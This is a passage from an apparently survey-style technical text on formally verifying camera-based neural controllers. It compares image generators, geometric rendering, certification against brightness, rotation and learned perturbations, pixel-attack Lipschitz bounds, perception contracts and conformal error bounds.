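On the cart-pole, the pole had to end within 12° (0.209 radians) of vertical. Enlarging the set by 0.093 radians takes up 5.3° of that on each side, so a proof is still possible, whereas enlarging it by 1.472 radians exceeds the entire limit. Most of the improvement came from removing the noise, and the command loss added a little more.

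Another version measured only how far the original run went outside the computed tube, so deviations inside the tube counted as zero. The current version contains neither bound. It limits its certificates to the loop with generated images and leaves their transfer to the image-based system for future work. The group's announcement, the University of Florida's *New preprint*, describes the earlier claim that the guarantees carry over to "the real image-based system". In these experiments, that system was a simulation in CARLA or in Gym, a collection of simple control problems. The announcement also calls the noise-free models "a tiny bit less picture-perfect", but the current version of the paper reports lower pixel errors for them than for the GAN.

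### Conditions that rescale the picture

Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes camera-based controllers hard to verify. Their stochastic world model g(s, c) takes the state s and a short list c of physical conditions, each with its own range. Despite its name, the model is deterministic, so two images of the same state can differ only if c differs.

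The state goes in first. A linear layer turns it into a coarse feature map, and L further stages each double the resolution:

h₀ = reshape(W₀s + b₀),  h_k = ReLU(BN(ConvT(h_{k−1}))).

ConvT is a transposed convolution and BN is batch normalisation, which after training amounts to a fixed rescaling of each channel. The conditions enter through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM:

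FiLM(h; c) = (1 + scale(c)) · h + shift(c).

Here scale and shift are linear functions of c plus a constant. They take a separate value for each channel, but the same value at every pixel. The model applies FiLM once to the last feature map and once to the image:

g(s, c) = tanh(FiLM(Conv(FiLM(h_L; c)); c)).

Both scale and shift are zero when training begins, so the model initially depends only on the state and learns the effect of the conditions during training.

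If we ignore the final tanh, setting scale(c) = −0.3c, with c running from 0 at noon to 1 at dusk, exactly reproduces the earlier dusk example, in which the sky, road and car all dim by 30%. The verifier then has to bound a line of images instead of a tolerance box with 1,024 dimensions. Shadows are harder because FiLM can make a channel stronger or weaker but cannot move anything within it. The generator has to lengthen a shadow as the sun sinks by fading between a few patterns that depend only on the state. The model for colour braking images has eight channels where FiLM is applied, and a count of its layers shows that only 44 of its 28,591 parameters involve the sun.

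Akinwande and colleagues chose layers that standard verifiers can bound. For example, they avoided layer normalisation because it divides by a number that depends on the input, and verifiers bound such divisions loosely. The one unusual operation multiplies scale by feature, both of which are uncertain. A McCormick relaxation encloses such a product between planes. If a brightness factor lies between 0.7 and 1 and a feature between 0.4 and 0.5, the true product at the midpoints is 0.3825, and the relaxation bounds it between 0.375 and 0.39. This gap is half the product of the two ranges' widths, 0.3 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.015, so halving both ranges cuts it to a quarter.

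### How closely the images match

For the colour braking images, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 runs in CARLA, with 13,056 frames. The only condition was the height of the sun, between 0° and 90°, which stayed constant during each run. The training loss combines the absolute pixel error with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Unlike Geng and colleagues' loss, it does not use the controller's commands. The table compares the generators on held-out frames, with pixel values from 0 to 1. RMSE is the square root of the average squared pixel error.

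| Images | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
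| Braking, colour | GAN with self-attention | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The taxiing rows are the fairest test because all the generators there were trained on frames of the same runway. The world models matched the held-out frames better than the GANs did, although the distilled GAN had been trained on those very frames. On the braking images, the held-out frames come from the world model's own recordings, while the GANs' training data are unpublished and may look different. In the colour row, the GAN draws a single image with its noise set to zero, while the world model also receives each frame's true sun height, and this extra input explains part of the gap.

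An RMSE of 0.118 is still large for a proof. Over the 3,072 values of a colour frame, it equals a Euclidean distance of about 6.5, about the same as changing 14 pixels from black to white.

### Why the sun may jump between frames

The proof allows the sun to take any height in its range at every step, even though it never moved during a training run. The verifier bounds the possible images separately at each step and does not record which value of c produced the previous image. This is conservative, because constant light is one of the permitted sequences, but a cell can stay unresolved because of flickering light that would never occur.

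If the light is constant during a run, an engineer can reduce this problem by repeating the proof nine times, each time with the sun confined to a different 10° band. Together the nine proofs cover every constant height. In each proof the sun can jump by at most 10°, and the narrower range also tightens the bounds on the FiLM products. This requires up to nine times as many proofs, and more if there are several conditions to divide.

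### The verification procedure

Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states of the braking benchmark into the usual 100×100 cells. They begin with the method that needs the least computation, simulating 5,000 random starts per cell under random conditions and rechecking any collision in more precise arithmetic. They count a cell as falsified if it has a confirmed collision, even if parts of the cell are safe.

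Forward analysis handles the remaining cells, computing linear bounds on the image, the command and the next state at each step. It verifies a cell once the upper bound on the speed reaches zero, provided the lower bound on the distance has stayed positive until then. If this fails, the procedure tunes the free parameters of the bounds, such as the slopes of the lines that enclose a ReLU, and splits the cell into 4, 16 or 36 smaller ones.

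Symbolic analysis then chains several steps before computing a bound, as Cai and colleagues do. Backward analysis over-approximates the states from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the remaining time. If the forward set at some intermediate step contains none of these states, the cell is safe, and the verifier doesn't have to follow the car until it stops.

| Cells decided by | Grey images, GAN of Cai and colleagues | Colour images, world model |
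|---|---|---|
| Sampling (falsified) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total verified | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Every cell on the grey images is now either verified or falsified, whereas Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 unresolved. The generator is their GAN, with its four noise inputs limited to ±0.01, so the result does not cover named physical conditions. It does show that better verification alone could resolve all the cells in the benchmark. Chaining steps, Cai and colleagues' main tool, decided only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it contributed so little.

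The colour result uses the world model, with the sun anywhere between 0° and 90°. The verification problem for the colour-image GAN does not fit in the memory of an H100, a data-centre GPU. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the last cells take as long as they did in the grey version.

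Akinwande and colleagues describe the colour benchmark as more than 80% resolved, but in many of the cells they count, the outcome does not depend on the camera. From about 3,780 cells, the car always stops in time without braking. Backward analysis verified almost exactly this number on the grey version, including all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved safe. This suggests that the proofs by Cai and colleagues covered only cars that would have stopped without braking. In about 3,300 other cells, some starting states lead to a collision even with full braking. The outcome can depend on the image in the remaining 2,900 or so cells, and Akinwande and colleagues have resolved roughly 1,100 of these, or 37%, on the colour version.

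The bounds are also computed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds hold despite rounding errors.

### The cost of attention

The colour result is also limited to a convolutional perception network, which Akinwande and colleagues used in place of the benchmark's original self-attention network. A convolution multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so a linear bound can represent it exactly. An attention layer computes its weights from the image. It multiplies pairs of feature vectors, takes exponentials of the results, divides by their sum, and multiplies the resulting weights by other features. When the image is uncertain, both factors in each of these products are uncertain, as in the FiLM product above, and attention has far more such products.

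To measure computing time, Akinwande and colleagues allotted 10 GPU-hours to each of three perception networks. For each network, they began with the same block of 100 cells, with starting distances of 10.8 to 16.8 m and speeds of 8.7 to 11.7 m/s. If they finished the block, they went on to other cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
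| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 |

This is about 5 minutes per verified cell for the convolutional network, 11 for the small attention network and nearly an hour for the original. The procedure takes the cells with the most clearance first, so the other 90 would probably be slower. At equal size, attention halves the number of proofs and does not improve accuracy. But the large network is more than twice as accurate, so an engineer who wants a proof within a reasonable time has to accept a worse distance estimate.

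### Computing the image from the scene's geometry

A generator can be a geometric formula instead of a learned model. In the simplest geometric model, the pinhole camera, an object of width W at distance d appears F·W/d pixels wide, where F is the focal length in pixels. A frame 32 pixels wide with a 60° field of view has F = 27.7. A car 1.8 m wide then spans 3.33 pixels at 15 m and 3.58 pixels at 13.94 m. The braking car's 1.06 m error margin therefore corresponds to a quarter of a pixel, which shows roughly how precisely any generator has to draw the obstacle.

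NNLander-VeriF, a tool that Santa Cruz and Shoukry built in 2022 for aircraft landing, derives constraints on the image directly from a range of camera positions. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that NNLander-VeriF allows only one kind of change, a rotation combined with a shift. Their method lets each object in the scene move differently.

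It treats the picture as a background Y₀ with cut-out shapes on top. Each shape has its own image Y and a mask m, which is 1 where the shape covers a pixel, 0 where it does not, and in between at the edges. With two shapes, the second in front of the first, each pixel is

Y₀(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + m₁Y₁(1 − m₂) + m₂Y₂.

The state determines where each shape goes. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the first link rotates by θ₁ around a fixed point. The second rotates by θ₂ and then moves to the end of the first, at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the first link in pixels.

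The existing tool DeepG bounds each pixel of each shape, and each mask, between two linear functions of the angles and shifts. It finds these functions by sampling and corrects them until they provably hold over the whole range. A modified version of CROWN combines the shapes and propagates the bounds through the controller and the dynamics. For example, if a dark link of brightness 0.2 covers a fraction m of a pixel on a background of brightness 0.9, the pixel's brightness is 0.9 − 0.7m. If m varies between 0.3 and 0.5 depending on the angle, the brightness lies between 0.55 and 0.69.

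Estornell and colleagues tested this on the cart-pole, pendulum and Acrobot, with colour images of up to 100×100 pixels and fully connected controllers. They obtained useful reachable sets for several steps ahead, far fewer than the braking benchmark's 238. The bounds loosened fastest for Acrobot's second link, whose position depends on both angles. Bounding one step's image at 100×100 pixels took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart-pole and 26 for Acrobot. The 100-fold increase in pixels from 10×10 to 100×100 increased the time only 7-fold for the cart-pole, 11-fold for Acrobot and 36-fold for the pendulum.

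Combining cut-out shapes is close to how flat computer drawings like these are made. Estornell and colleagues note that methods with learned generators may miss images that the camera could produce, because the generator is only an approximation. Their own method gives a true over-approximation as long as the scene decomposes into shapes that move in known ways, which a street with trees, reflections and pedestrians probably would not. They also say that a real deployment would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. Their general formula includes brightness and contrast, as a factor and an offset on each pixel, much like FiLM, but they tested only movement.

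### The disagreement over extra inputs

Geng and colleagues consider noise inputs fundamentally unsuited to verification. In one example, they held a pendulum's state almost fixed and let two noise inputs vary by ±0.1. The pendulum smeared across neighbouring pixels, and background pixels that should have been black could reach grey levels of 5 to 10. They argue that longer training cannot fix this, because the spread comes from the noise rather than from a badly fitted model.

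Akinwande and colleagues agree that bounding noise is of little use when the noise has no physical meaning, but they name the variation instead of removing it. If the training images show the same state in different light, a model with one image per state learns something like their average. For example, the earlier car at 14.9 m reads its distance as 15.5 m in dry weather and 16.5 m in rain, and the averaged image might read as 15.9 m. The car in the model then brakes at once and stops in time, so the proof succeeds, but the actual car in the rain brakes one decision too late and hits the obstacle.

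Earlier versions of Geng and colleagues' paper had a possible answer to this. If some of the sampled runs take place in rain, the measured gap between the runs grows, and so does the enlarged reachable set. The statistics, rather than the generator, would then account for the variation. The current version has no such bound, and it lists large lighting changes among the things the model may handle poorly.

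The published results do not settle the matter because the two groups tested different systems. Akinwande and colleagues use 32×32 images and allow 238 steps, while Geng and colleagues use 96×96 images and follow their braking car for far fewer. The colour results suggest that one named condition does not make the bounds useless, since in about 900 of the verified cells the car could hit the obstacle if the controller failed to brake. Akinwande and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would be to verify the same cells again with the sun fixed and count how many more are verified as safe.

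For a robot in a windowless warehouse with constant lighting, one image per state may be a reasonable model, and it takes less computation to verify. It is not enough outdoors, where adding physical conditions to the model accounts only for the conditions added. The colour proof covers every height of the sun above the horizon, but not rain, a dirty lens or a different street.

Neither group has a proof that connects its generator to a real camera. For the named conditions, the proof would have to show the same coverage condition as for a GAN, with c in place of the noise. For the deterministic model, it would have to show that the generated image of s produces the same command as the real image of s under every nuisance. Both groups instead measure how well their images and commands agree with those of a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step.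 The sun's height would be easy to add to a real recording because it can be calculated from the time and place, but cloud, glare and dirt would have to be measured.

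## Proving that the encoder ignores a range of image changes

The generator-based proofs bound the chain from state to command again at every step. A verifier can also study the encoder on its own and prove, once, that a permitted change to the image moves the state block by no more than a known amount. Let h(o, c) be the image o after a change with parameters c, such as a brightness factor. The property to prove is

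‖E_s(h(o, c)) − E_s(o)‖ ≤ τ  for every c in a range C.

If h has a formula, the verifier can place it in front of the encoder as an extra layer. The image o becomes constants inside that layer, so the only input left is c, which is often one or two numbers. The usual tools for bounding a network's outputs then apply.

### A camera with two pixels

A toy camera shows why the change has to be part of the network. Its two pixels have the values b·s and b·(1 − s), where s is the state and the brightness b is anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The encoder divides the first pixel by the sum of the two:

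b·s / (b·s + b·(1 − s)) = s.

It reads the state exactly at every brightness, so τ = 0. But suppose the verifier is given only the range of each pixel. At s = 0.5, both pixels lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and their sum lies between 0.5 and 1. Plain interval arithmetic therefore puts the reading in [0.25/1, 0.5/0.5] = [0.25, 1].

Part of this excess comes from ignoring that the first pixel appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A perfect verifier would account for this, but if it treated the pixels as independent, it would still get [1/3, 2/3]. The lower end comes from the image (0.25, 0.5), which no better algorithm can exclude because the encoder outputs 1/3 there. This output is correct, since the camera records exactly this image when s = 1/3 and b = 0.75. The box of pixel ranges therefore contains images of other states. If s were a position on a 60 m road, as a fraction of its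 length, the range would run from 20 to 40 m.

Bounding the image change and the encoder together removes the problem. Both pixels equal 0.5b, their sum is b, and the reading is 0.5b/b = 0.5. A tool that cannot cancel the b can instead split the range of b into pieces. For a piece from b₁ to b₂, interval arithmetic gives a reading between 0.5·b₁/b₂ and 0.5·b₂/b₁, so with 100 equal pieces every reading lies between 0.495 and 0.505. Splitting the box of pixels, however finely, cannot give a range narrower than [1/3, 2/3].

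### Brightness, rotation and blur

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built this idea into a tool for image classifiers called Semantify-NN. Its layer for brightness and contrast changes each pixel x to

min(max((1 + ε_c)·x + ε_b, 0), 1).

The clipping at 0 and 1 can be written as a difference of two ReLUs, so existing verifiers can handle the layer without modification. Similar layers change the hue, saturation or lightness.

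The table gives the largest change certified for a classifier of German traffic signs, averaged over 200 images, each tested against one randomly chosen wrong label. The "independent pixels" column comes from calculating how much each pixel can change, while ignoring that the pixels change together. The last column gives the change at which a grid search found an error, so no certificate could be larger.

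| Change | Independent pixels | Change as a layer | Layer, with range split | Error found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (full circle = 6) | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The certified change in lightness rises from little more than one grey level out of 256 with independent pixels to a third of the scale with the layer and splitting.

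Rotation is much harder to certify. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of nearby original pixels. The weight of any one original pixel is zero for most angles but rises sharply, sometimes to 1, within a narrow range. Straight-line bounds fit such a spike poorly, and without splitting, the certified rotation for the traffic signs was 0.041°.

There is also a geometric reason. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when a linear-bound verifier certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every mixture of those images. This adds no difficulty for brightness changes. Until pixels clip, brightening moves the image along a straight line, so a mixture of two brightened images is another brightened image. Rotation moves the image along a curve, so a mixture of two rotated images is generally not a rotated image. For example, averaging an arrow pointing left with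 an arrow pointing right gives a faint double-headed arrow. If any mixture belongs to another class, a single pass cannot certify the set, however good the classifier is.

The verifier therefore has to split the range of angles, but ordinary splitting took around 40,000 pieces for small photographs and handwritten digits. Mohapatra and colleagues reduced the computation by working through 0.5° at a time. They divided each 0.5° interval into 100 smaller ones, computed each neuron's range separately on each, then merged the ranges into one shared set of linear bounds. This raised the certified rotation for traffic signs to 31.5°, close to the 33.4° at which the search found errors. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs, the certified rotation was only 10.7°, while the search found errors at 30.8°.

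How hard blur is to verify depends on how the designer parameterizes it. A layer that blends the sharp image with one fixed blurred copy, (1 − t)·o + t·blurred(o), is linear in t, like a brightness change. If the width of the blur varies instead, the Gaussian weights of the neighbouring pixels change nonlinearly with the width, and the image again follows a curved path.

### Changes learned from data

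No short formula describes how fog or snow changes an image, but a generative model can learn these changes from examples. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a conditional variational autoencoder for each kind of change and used it as the extra layer. The layer takes an image and a latent vector z and produces an altered image. The proof covers every z of length up to δ. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they certified.

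| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Digits | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

Here δ is measured in standard deviations of the latent distribution, so "δ = 0.5" for fog does not correspond to any visibility in metres. Even with a single latent variable, this range would cover only 38% of the distribution. The unlabelled noise inputs of a GAN have the same problem.

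A learned layer also loosens the verifier's bounds. Image generators usually end in sigmoids, S-shaped functions that squeeze each pixel value between 0 and 1. A verifier encloses the curve between two lines and may then report a failure at a point that is not on the curve. Wu and colleagues' method adds a bent line that excludes this point, then tries the verification again. For one generator and classifier, this raised the average certifiable δ for fog from 0.273 to 0.287 and the average time from 34 to 141 seconds.

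Designers can train an encoder to be easy to verify, but Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that this doesn't help with the generator in front of it. They describe each ReLU by quadratic constraints, which are tighter than linear ones, and their solver's memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its fourth power. For networks not trained for verification, this raised the share of images certified against small pixel changes from 1% to 88% on digits and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10.

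Restricting the latent codes to a line also keeps the bounds tight. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then decode the points between the two codes, which show the head turning. A linear layer maps a line segment to another segment, and a ReLU bends it only where a value crosses zero. Their tool, ApproxLine, can therefore follow the line through the decoder and classifier as a chain of segments. When the chain gets too long, it replaces groups of short segments with boxes. For one face, it proved that at least 32 of 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", stay the same throughout the turn. Methods based on convex sets also have to include the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, in which the two faces overlap. Two such methods proved nothing in a comparison on images of digits.

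Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, aim for complete certification, in which the verifier settles every case as robust or not. They explain that this was already possible for simple pixel changes that follow a straight line. Rotations and filters follow curves, so earlier tools checked a larger set of images than these changes produce and left some cases undecided. Their framework, GCert, relies on generators trained so that images change continuously along the latent directions and different kinds of change stay independent. It works with existing verifiers, including ExactLine, which analyzes a network exactly along a line segment. Yuan and colleagues report complete certification with moderate computation for weather filters, changes of artistic style, and changes such as opening or closing the eyes. The certification covers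 only images the generator can produce, and real fog may look different from all of them.

### Skipping the decoder

These proofs need a lot of computation when the decoder is detailed, but a crude decoder may fail to draw the change, so the classifier appears to ignore it. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) avoid both problems by removing the decoder from the proof. They split the classifier into early layers, which turn the image into features, and late layers, which turn the features into a label. An invertible network then turns the features into a latent code. To check the line between the codes of two photographs, the verifier maps the line back to features through the inverse network and runs only the late layers. The decoder is still useful for training and for displaying counterexamples.

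Hanspal and Lomuscio compared the two approaches on a face classifier with 72,000 ReLUs and 128×128-pixel inputs, using 100 lines showing a head turn.

| What the verifier analyses | Proved | Failures found | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large decoder and whole classifier | 0 | 21 | 79 | – |
| Smaller decoder and whole classifier | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35 |
| Inverse network and last layers | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |

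The last row is fast because the verifier handles 64 activations and leaves out nearly all of the classifier. If the features of a half-turned head don't lie on the verified path, the proof does not cover that head. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that such latent sets may be incomplete, and they measure how far the codes of intermediate images lie from the line. On faces, only 34% of the counterexamples still fooled the whole classifier after decoding, although a short local search around each one then found a real failure.

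With this shortcut, the proof omits what matters most for a controller, which is how the early layers respond to a changed image. Those layers act as an encoder.

### From one photograph to every state

All of these certificates start from a particular photograph, and most concern a label. A controller needs more on both counts. The car may be at any distance, and a distance reading has no margin like the one that lets a classifier's scores drift without changing the label. The solution is to let the state vary along with the conditions:

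|E_s(g(s, c)) − s| ≤ ε  for every s in a cell and every c in its range,

where g is an image generator driven by the state and named conditions. For the generated images, this is exactly the error bound that the low-dimensional proof needs. On the braking benchmark, 100 distance cells and nine bands of sun height would require 900 such bounds, which every later proof about the loop could reuse. The price is some looseness, because the loop analysis no longer knows which error belongs to which state within a cell.

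The 2025 and 2026 tools from Estornell and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues already handle images that vary in this way, but they bound the controller's command rather than the encoder's error. In the braking benchmark, the perception network outputs a distance before the command is computed, so the same calculation could also bound the error in that distance.

### Deliberate pixel attacks

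An attacker who can alter the camera signal can make changes that light could not. Suppose the toy camera has s = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so both pixels are 0.25. If the attacker adds 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the image becomes (0.35, 0.15) and the encoder outputs 0.7. The certificate for brightness is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this image, because at s = 0.5 the two pixels are equal at every brightness.

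The tolerance box, a poor model of dusk, is the right model here. One way to cover every image in the box at once is a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that

‖E_s(o′) − E_s(o)‖ ≤ L · (largest pixel difference between o and o′).

For the toy encoder, L = 2 on images whose pixels add up to at least 0.5. The attack above reached this limit, since it changed each pixel by 0.1 and moved the reading by 0.2. The same bound is almost useless for lighting changes. Dimming from b = 1 to b = 0.5 changes each pixel by 0.25, so the bound allows the reading to move by 0.5, although the reading does not move. A designer concerned about both dimming and tampering therefore needs a separate certificate for each.

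A Lipschitz bound also helps when the image generator is imperfect. If every pixel of the real image is within r of the generated one, the two readings differ by at most L·r, and the verifier can add this amount to ε. This still requires establishing r for the real camera.

Any encoder can tolerate only limited image changes, because it must respond to the distance itself. Suppose the earlier dark car, with brightness 0.25 on a road of 0.5, appears in a 32-pixel frame with a 60° field of view, and only its width changes with distance. Between 15 m and 12.88 m, each side of the car moves outwards by 0.27 pixels, which changes any pixel by at most 0.068. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.034, about 9/255, can turn both images into the same intermediate image. Whatever distance the encoder outputs for that image, it is wrong by at least 1.06 m for one of the two distances. At this tolerance,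 no training or verification method could therefore certify an error below 1.06 m, the braking car's entire error margin, without a sharper camera.

### What certified robustness costs

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show what current training methods achieve for classifiers. Adversarial training, which feeds the network attacked images, produces classifiers that withstand known attacks but are very hard to verify. Their method, AD-CERT, uses such a classifier as a teacher and trains a second network to minimise

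(1 − α) · (disagreement with the teacher on attacked images) + α · (worst-case loss from interval bounds).

The first term preserves accuracy, and the second makes the network easy to verify. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size as the braking frames.

| Tolerance per pixel | Network | Correct on unaltered images (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7 | about 0 |
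| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| 2/255 | SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | 40.4 |

The teachers' zeros are estimates based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. At 2/255, the teacher withstood a standard set of attacks on 72% of the images, so most of the certificates are missing because the proof is difficult. Making the network verifiable lowers ordinary accuracy by 9 percentage points at 2/255 and by 20 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, AD-CERT certifies only 28% of the images at a tolerance of one grey level.

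SortNet is an older design with a Lipschitz bound of 1 built into its architecture. Multiplying the layers' bounds usually gives a loose bound for an ordinary network, since ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 1,024 even if the network never stretches any difference that far. In SortNet no layer can stretch differences, so the product stays at 1. When the highest score leads the next by m, no pixel change smaller than m/2 can alter the label, and checking this takes one run of the network instead of a search. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, but at 2/255 it is behind AD-CERT on both measures.

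These percentages are shares of test images, but a closed-loop proof needs the bound at every state the car can reach. The tolerances are also too small for most physical changes. The earlier dusk example needs a tolerance of 0.24, or 61/255. A sticker on the back of the stopped car changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255. Mohapatra and colleagues certify against square patches by trying every position and size, but they fix the patch's pattern in advance, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who chooses a different pattern.

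## Estimating the encoder's error from samples

For most cameras, nobody has proved a bound on the encoder's error. An engineer can instead drive the car with an accurate reference sensor, record how far each encoder reading is from the true distance, and choose ε from the recorded errors. The verifier then treats the encoder's error as a disturbance of size ε, as in the low-dimensional loop. The proof about that loop stays the same, but ε now depends on an assumption about how the recorded frames relate to those the car will encounter later.

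### Error bounds near the training data

One such assumption is smoothness. Dean and colleagues suppose that each state produces one image and that, within some radius r of a training state s′, the difference between the error e(s) and the error e(s′) is at most S times the distance between the two states. Then

‖e(s)‖ ≤ ‖e(s′)‖ + S · ‖s − s′‖.

For example, suppose the encoder is wrong by 0.3 m on a training frame taken 15 m from the obstacle, and S is 0.2. The braking car can tolerate an error of 1.06 m, so the encoder is accurate enough within (1.06 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3.8 m of that frame, provided r is at least 3.8 m.

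The engineer has to estimate S as well. Dean and colleagues sample states densely around each training state and take the steepest slope they observe, Ŝ. The true maximum may lie between samples, so they add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + h/τ) + L·h/τ.

Here every state within the radius is at most h from a sample, and the steepest slope occurs at least τ from the training state. L limits how fast the error can change between any two states in the neighbourhood. With Ŝ = 0.2, h = 0.1 m, τ = 1 m and L = 0.5, the bound on S is 0.27, and the 3.8 m shrinks to 2.8 m. The number of samples depends on the number of state variables, not the number of pixels. For r = 4 m and h = 0.1 m, the formula gives 40 samples per training state with one variable and 2.56 million with four. But τ and L remain assumptions, and if the light can vary, the method also requires a bound on the encoder's response to it.

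A bound of this kind applies only while the system stays near the data. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) makes this a condition on the controller. Suppose the error is at most ε while the position stays within r of the origin. The position can exceed the largest target position by an amount a from imperfect tracking, plus bε from the encoder's errors. The controller must satisfy

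largest target + a + bε ≤ r.

With targets up to 5 m, a = 1 m, b = 2 and ε = 0.5 m, the system stays within 7 m, so the error bound must hold out to 7 m. The system can't leave this region while the bound holds inside it, as with the domain D in the low-dimensional proof.

### Perception contracts

Hsieh and colleagues' perception contracts replace the single number ε with a set of permitted readings for each state. A verifier proves correctness (the system is safe if every reading is permitted), but engineers can only check conformance (every real reading is permitted) on data.

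Mitra and colleagues explain that a network verifier cannot prove conformance because a contract relates the network's output to the true state, which is not an input to the network. They describe optimisation methods that find a contract by maximising agreement with the recorded data, subject to a hard constraint of correctness. The proof then succeeds by construction, but how often the real network breaks the contract remains an open question.

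A fixed ε is the simplest contract. Mitra and colleagues say it works in fairly stationary environments but is too restrictive when conditions vary more. Other contracts use logical formulas, decision trees or small neural networks to describe sets whose shape varies with the state.

Contracts can also help find the conditions under which a system is safe. The procedure starts with a wide range of conditions and builds a contract for them. If either conformance or correctness fails, it removes some conditions and tries again, always keeping at least one in which the system is known to work. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to two flight systems with 6 and 12 state dimensions: an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The analysis identified conditions for a safe landing and flagged others, such as a low sun, that could make it unsafe.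 Because conformance was tested only on samples, the conditions identified as safe are safe only if unsampled images behave like the sampled ones.

Some verification methods use error frequencies instead of a set of permitted readings. They divide the states into bins and count how often the network outputs each bin for each true one. These frequencies and the dynamics together give a Markov model, and a tool such as PRISM can then compute the probability of an accident. The simplest version assumes that errors at successive steps are independent given the true state. Under that assumption, a network that misreads 5% of frames has about a 0.01% probability of misreading three in a row. But if the misreadings are caused by low sun that lasts for several seconds, the probability is close to 5%.

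### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a sample of errors into a bound without assuming that the error is smooth or follows a particular distribution. The engineer measures the error on each of a set of calibration frames that were not used in training. The method assumes that the calibration errors and the next error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as is true of independent draws from one distribution.

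With N calibration errors, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is therefore k/(N + 1), or more if there are ties. To limit the miss rate to α, the engineer takes

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 199 calibration errors and a miss rate of 5%, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest error is 0.8 m, the next error is at most 0.8 m with at least 95% probability. The nine larger errors do not affect this bound, whether they are 0.9 m or 50 m.

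The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For 19 out of 20 sets of 199 frames, the true share of new errors within the bound lies between about 92% and 98%.

### From one frame to a whole run

If each step has a 5% miss rate and misses are independent, all 100 errors in a 100-step run stay within their bounds only 0.6% of the time. Misses are usually not independent, but a union bound holds under any dependence because it adds up the risks of the individual steps. To keep the total risk at 5%, each step may contribute only 0.05%. The formula then requires N + 1 ≥ 1/0.0005, so at least 1,999 samples. With fewer, the required rank would be beyond the largest sampled error. The samples should come from separate runs, since neighbouring frames of one run tend to have similar errors. The 238 steps of the braking benchmark would need 4,759 runs.

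The resulting bounds are also loose. With 1,999 samples, the bound for each step is the largest recorded error. Suppose low sun affects one frame in 1,000 and causes a 5 m overestimate, as in an earlier example. The sample for a given step then has an 86% chance of containing at least one such frame, which would make the bound for that step at least 5 m.

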